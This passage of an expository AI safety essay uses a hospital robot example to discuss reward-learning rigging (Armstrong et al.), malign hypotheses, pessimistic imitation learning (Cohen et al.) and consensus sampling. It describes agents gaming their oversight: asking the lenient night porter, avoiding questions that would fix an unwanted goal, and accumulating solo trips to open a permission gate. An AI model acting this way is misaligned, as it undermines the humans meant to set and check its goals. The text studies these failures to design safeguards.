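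Simple learners behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards had not changed and each learner still looked only one step ahead. Learners that had happened to cooperate were receiving the benefits when the training selected which learners to copy.

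A hospital could set up the same selection by accident. Suppose it runs 20 robots and each month copies the software and records of the four that phoned least onto the four that phoned most. A robot that has made many solo trips will phone less, so its habits will spread through the fleet, whether or not any robot planned this.

This can also happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, again set to look only one step ahead. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating. Rewards were higher then whichever move it made, so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

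Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from what it did. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. It would probably do little for the robots either, because a robot moved to another ward keeps its visit counts. If the whole fleet shared one record, no robot would gain an advantage from its own solo trips, but 450 unvetted trips by one robot would open the gate for all 20.

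### Choosing whom to ask

A gate that counts only vetted experience is harder for the robot to influence, but the robot may still be able to choose who does the vetting. Suppose the day porter forbids the corridor past the recovery room, while the night porter, who has never seen it busy, allows it. The robot can get permission to use the corridor by waiting to ask the night porter.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier and earns the child a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

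A learning process here is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues call it uninfluenceable if the environment μ alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then affect what it finds out about μ, but they can't change which goal is right. A weaker property is that the process is unriggable, which means that no policy can change the expected reward function the agent ends up with. The parents illustrate the difference:

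| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, they proved that an unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough.

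A riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward with certainty under every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father, even though asking her is worse by the standards of both careers. The theorem is that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy give up reward in this way.

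In a simulation, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but its goal would stay an even mix of two careers until it asked. It never asked and went straight for the money, scoring 4.9 by its own mixed goal. By the goal the parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, compared with 0.9 for an agent that simply did what they wanted. This is a problem for the argument behind the off-switch game, that uncertainty about its objective gives an agent a reason to ask. The argument holds if the answer reveals a fact that the agent can't change, but an uncertain agent may prefer not to hear an answer that creates its objective.

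Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the right goal as the one the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For the robot, the rule might be that only the porter on duty at the noon inspection decides about corridors. The robot could still phone at night, but the answer wouldn't count. This method requires designers to decide a lot in advance, and they concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

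### Inputs from outsiders

Other people can also influence what looks familiar to the agent. Plaut and colleagues' proof and the KWIK guarantees both hold even when an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. If the mentor answers honestly and the familiarity test is correct, the adversary can do little more than waste the mentor's time.

Learned signals have no such guarantee. Someone who controls part of what the robot observes might make a new situation resemble a familiar one, and someone who can write to its memory might add false records of experience. A hospital can guard against false records by letting only the porters' own system add to the vetted record. That doesn't prevent someone from making a new situation look familiar, because the gate still depends on what its network treats as similar.

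### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

The most worrying case is an agent that has learned a malign hypothesis, one that fits all past experience but will lead to harm later. For example, a model of the porter might match everything the porter has done so far but predict that the porter will send the robot down the stairs on its 1,000th delivery. The first 999 deliveries can't distinguish this model from an accurate one, so a robot that follows whichever model is most probable could fall on the 1,000th.

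The main theoretical reply is to keep many hypotheses and ask whenever the leading ones disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed a version for an agent that imitates a mentor. It works like this:

1. The agent starts with a list of models of the mentor, each with an initial weight.
2. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the mentor chose.
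3. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as a leading one if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
4. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1. The agent uses whatever is left over to ask the mentor.

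Suppose an honest and a malign model are both leading when the 1,000th delivery begins.

| Move | Honest model | Malign model | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The robot goes left by itself 10% of the time and phones the porter the other 90%. If the porter chooses "forward", the malign model's weight drops to zero, because that model assigned the move zero probability.

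The robot is protected as long as the true model of the porter is among its leading models, because it then never takes a move alone with a higher probability than the porter would. If the porter would never choose the stairs, the robot will never choose them alone. It therefore doesn't have to recognize which model is malign. Solo trips can't weaken this protection, since only the porter's choices affect the models' weights. After 450 solo trips past the recovery room, the robot has no more evidence than before about what the porter would do there.

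### What the protection requires

The list of models has to include the true model of the mentor. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model will never match a person exactly. They think an approximate model might be good enough, but they don't prove it.

The designer also has to set α well below the true model's initial weight w, which nobody knows exactly. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w. If w is one in a million, α has to be one in 100 million for this bound to keep the chance at or below 1%.

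The agent asks more questions when α is smaller. Cohen and colleagues prove that it asks less and less often, but with those values and four possible moves, their bound would allow the robot to phone on every step for about 10^32 steps. They consider the bound's dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

The paper's own example went much better. An imitator took over from a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't suit them. The imitator had a list of 531,441 models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theoretical bound for this example is about 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. However,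 the list included the travel agent's true behaviour, and the world was very simple.

Cohen and colleagues also compare whole runs to show that events very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. This requires a condition they call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the mentor may react to who has been choosing the actions. A porter who gets careless after 50 calls would break this condition, and so would nurses who make way for the robot only when a porter is guiding it.

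Taking the lowest probability also helps when the imitator restrains another agent that seeks reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an imitator which averages over its hypotheses is a weaker restraint, because it gives some probability to bizarre actions that it can't rule out, and a strong optimizer will find them. A pessimistic imitator, which takes the lowest probability, excludes actions that the mentor might never take. The paper acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

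### One network judging itself

A single trained network doesn't have this protection. Training usually produces one set of weights, and so one prediction of what the porter would do. If that prediction is malign, there is no honest model to compare it with. The network could also estimate its own uncertainty, but that estimate would come from the same weights and would be no better trained on the 1,000th delivery than the prediction is.

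Designers could train several networks and have the agent ask for help when they disagree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a similar method for generative models, in which the system abstains when too few models agree. Its introductory result concerns the median of the probabilities that the models give each output. If a majority of the models are safe, the risk of an unsafe output is at most the sum of those models' risks divided by their overlap, which is the amount of probability they all place on the same outputs. With two safe models out of three, each with a 0.1% risk and an overlap of 0.5, the limit is (0.1% + 0.1%)/0.5 = 0.4%. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), aims to tolerate any behaviour from a minority of the models, including collusion.

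These guarantees need enough safe models, and networks trained in similar ways may fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

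Asking for help whenever the models disagree would do better than voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time. A gate that acted only on unanimous answers would rarely have been wrong, although it would have asked about many questions that the best model could answer. This is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but a malign hypothesis might fit the training data so well that every network learns it. The networks would then agree on the 1,000th delivery, and the robot would take the stairs without phoning. Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this because the honest model is on its list from the start and only the porter's choices can count against that model. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a handful of trained networks will include an honest one.
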